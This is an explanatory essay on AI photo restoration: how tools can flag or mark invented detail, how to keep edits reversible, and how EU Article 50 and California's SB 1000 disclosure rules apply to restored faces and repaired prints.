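Most editors produce a finished picture and leave the user to discover what they invented. Tran, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Cinematography*, tried the opposite order for film. Their tool is for film-makers who want AI to change a camera movement after shooting a scene. Before anything is generated, it marks the parts of the new shot that the footage doesn't support:

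- surfaces that the camera never saw from a suitable angle
- details that it recorded too coarsely for the new framing
- moments of a performance that it did not capture from that side

The film-maker can then choose a less ambitious movement, shoot more footage or accept the invented content. Seven experienced film-makers tried the tool and used its markings to revise their shots. Where the tool can't track the scene, it reports "unknown" instead of suggesting that the evidence is there.

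Nobody can go back and reshoot a photograph from 1935, but a restoration tool could use two of the same categories. A torn corner is a surface with no evidence at all. A small face is a detail with too little evidence, and Tran and colleagues measure this as a ratio:

requested detail ÷ recorded detail

If a face is 20 pixels wide in the scan and the user wants it 200 pixels wide, the ratio is 10. At any ratio above 1, the tool has to invent detail. For old prints, the tool would have to estimate how much detail the photograph holds instead of counting pixels, because a high-resolution scan of a blurred face is still blurred. The user could then ask for a smaller enlargement or look for another print.

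Several other design choices would reduce the harm once editing starts. The tool can confine changes to the region the user selected and paste them back onto the scan. It can leave lettering alone if text-recognition software can't read the words with confidence. For a large gap, it can offer several fills so that the user sees where they differ. Most people will still pick one and forget the others, so the tool should save the alternatives with the file.

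The tool can also mark what it invented. Punnappurath and colleagues proposed that cameras store a map with each photograph, showing which pixels AI may have made up. A restoration tool could let viewers switch such a map on and off over the picture. The map would be most useful for edits confined to a region. If the tool had redrawn the entire frame, an accurate map would cover all of it and wouldn't help viewers find a specific addition, such as a new child in the corner.

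Copies often lose hidden data, so the exported picture also needs a visible mark. A thin outline around the repaired corner would keep the repair detectable, as conservators prefer. Many users would turn the outline off, but if it were on by default, leaving a repair unmarked would at least be a deliberate choice.

### Edits that someone can undo

The simplest way to make an edit reversible is to keep the source. An editor could save every result as a new file, never overwrite the upload, and export the two pictures together. This takes little effort, and it would prevent the worst outcome for a family, in which only the enhanced portrait survives.

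For cameras that add detail with AI, Masud and colleagues developed a more compact method. While the phone still has the picture from before the AI step, it trains a very small neural network to calculate the difference between the two versions. It then stores the network in the photograph's file, where it takes up 180 KB. Anyone who later wants the earlier version runs the network and subtracts the result:

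recovered picture = enhanced picture − estimated difference

The recovery is close but not exact. The table shows the typical error per pixel, converted from the researchers' scores, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). For comparison, it includes a program that tried to undo the enhancement without stored data.

| Type of enhancement | With stored data | Without stored data |
|---|---|---|
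| Fourfold enlargement of photographs | about 6 | about 6 |
| Fourfold enlargement of text | about 7 | about 11 |
| Brightening of dark pictures | about 4 | about 18 |

The stored data helped most with text and dark pictures. In one example, the phone's processing had made a QR code unreadable, but the code was readable in the recovered version.

The method suits a family that copies old prints with a phone, because the phone may otherwise discard the only version without invented detail. It is less suitable for editing a scan, because Masud and colleagues trained it to reverse zoom and low-light enhancement, not edits such as adding a guest to a wedding photograph. An archive would also want its exact original pixels back.

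An editor that changes only a selected region can make its edits exactly reversible by saving the region's original pixels. The repaired corner of the 1935 negative measures 600 × 450 pixels, so at one byte per pixel for a black-and-white scan, the original corner would take up 270 KB uncompressed. Putting it back would restore the scan exactly, provided that the editor had not changed the rest of the image and had saved the file without loss.

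Both methods fail if a website strips the extra data from the file. Masud and colleagues also leave it to others to protect that data from tampering, so a forger might be able to replace it and make the method recover a false original.

### What the law requires

European law now requires many of these tools to disclose what they do, under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 but left the transparency duties largely in place. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*, generative tools on the market before 2 August had an extension, now expired, until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

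Two of the Article's duties matter for old pictures. Companies that provide generative tools must mark the output in a machine-readable form and provide a way to detect the mark. Anyone who uses such a tool professionally to make a deep fake must label it visibly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

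The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define deep fakes to include depictions of people or events that could plausibly have existed, so a picture of an invented Holocaust victim would count. The guidelines give AI videos of realistic Holocaust scenes on social media as an example of content that does not qualify for the lighter labelling rules for art and fiction. The duty extends to people outside the EU who post deep fakes on the open internet, so the owner of a Facebook page in Pakistan could be covered, though the duty could be hard to enforce there. Platforms that merely host such pictures have no labelling duty under these transparency obligations.

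A family historian working at home has no labelling duty either, since the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. The company behind the tool still has to mark the picture, unless the AI only assists with standard editing or the changes do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. These exceptions apply to each picture, not to the whole product, so the same tool may have to mark one restoration but not another.

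The Commission lists noise reduction, sharpening, "edge image completion" and the conversion of black-and-white pictures to colour as exempt edits. According to the law firm Covington, an earlier draft treated colourising as a substantive change that required marking. The reversal is convenient for families, but it is unfortunate for historians because many added colours are guesses.

The guidelines generally exempt colourising, but they require companies to mark pictures in which AI changes a person's skin colour. A program that gave Rosa white skin, as the colouriser of the 1863 portrait did, would arguably have changed her skin colour, so it is unclear whether the exemption would apply.

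The first requirements of California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and covered services with more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). An amendment, SB 1000, replaced much of this on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the size threshold, so small restoration services now have to comply too. The amendment also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label.

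The amendment kept a hidden disclosure that must be very difficult to remove, and extended it from pictures that AI creates to pictures that AI alters. The law's text, in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), requires the disclosure to name the company and the system, give the date and time, and convey "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content". If the disclosure must state which of the two happened, software could distinguish a repaired photograph from an invented scene. That seems the better reading, because pictures that AI neither created nor altered need no disclosure. In Europe, a company can comply without recording a picture's full history.

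California exempts "minor modification", which it defines by a list of operations that includes sharpening, scaling, cropping, noise removal, and changes to brightness, contrast or colour. Unlike the European exception, this one applies whether or not the edit changes the meaning. The table applies both laws to the six requests. Its results are interpretations, since the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

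| Request | Must the company mark it in the EU? | Must it add the hidden disclosure in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a tear | Probably not for a plain wall; yes for an invented person | Yes |
| Sharpen a blurred face | Depends on how much the face changes | Arguably not |
| Redraw small print | Probably, if the new words could change the meaning | Yes |
| Remove a cigarette or a caricature | Yes, if this changes the picture's meaning | Yes |
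| Repair a photograph showing insignia | The same as for any other tear | Yes |
| Add a person | Yes | Yes |

### On which side does a restored face fall?

The Commission's guidelines give "sharpening for enhanced clarity" as an example of an exempt edit and "substantial facial modification" as an example of one that requires marking. Most people who restore a face would describe what they want as something like sharpening, but the guidelines don't address what happens when a request to sharpen a face modifies it substantially.

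A company could argue that the person in the picture is still the same person and that the user asked for no change of meaning. CAPA similarly counts the face-recovery feature in Topaz's photo software as "safe" for its own purposes. This is reasonable for a large, clear face with a scratch across the cheek, where the eyes, nose and mouth are all in the scan.

The argument is much less convincing for a face in the back row of a school photograph, since small faces fared worst in Ren and colleagues' tests. In a portrait, the features that make someone recognisable are a large part of the meaning. If the model supplied the mouth and the direction of gaze, it has altered the picture substantially, whatever the edit is called.

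The hard cases lie in between. A company has no picture of the true face to check against, but it could shrink the restored face to its original size and compare it with the scan. A mismatch would show that the model had changed something, but many different faces look the same at 20 pixels wide, so a match would prove little. When a company can't tell whether its software recovered a feature or invented it, it is safer to mark the picture.

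California's list, by contrast, exempts sharpening and scaling if read literally, no matter what they do to a face, although a court might decide that giving a face new eyes and teeth is not a "minor" modification. A company that sells the same editor in both places could avoid the question by marking every face its model redraws.

None of this will help with portraits that people have already restored. The EU does not require anyone to mark pictures made before 2 August 2026. The Commission encourages people who have unlabelled deep fakes to label them, but doesn't expect them to audit their collections.
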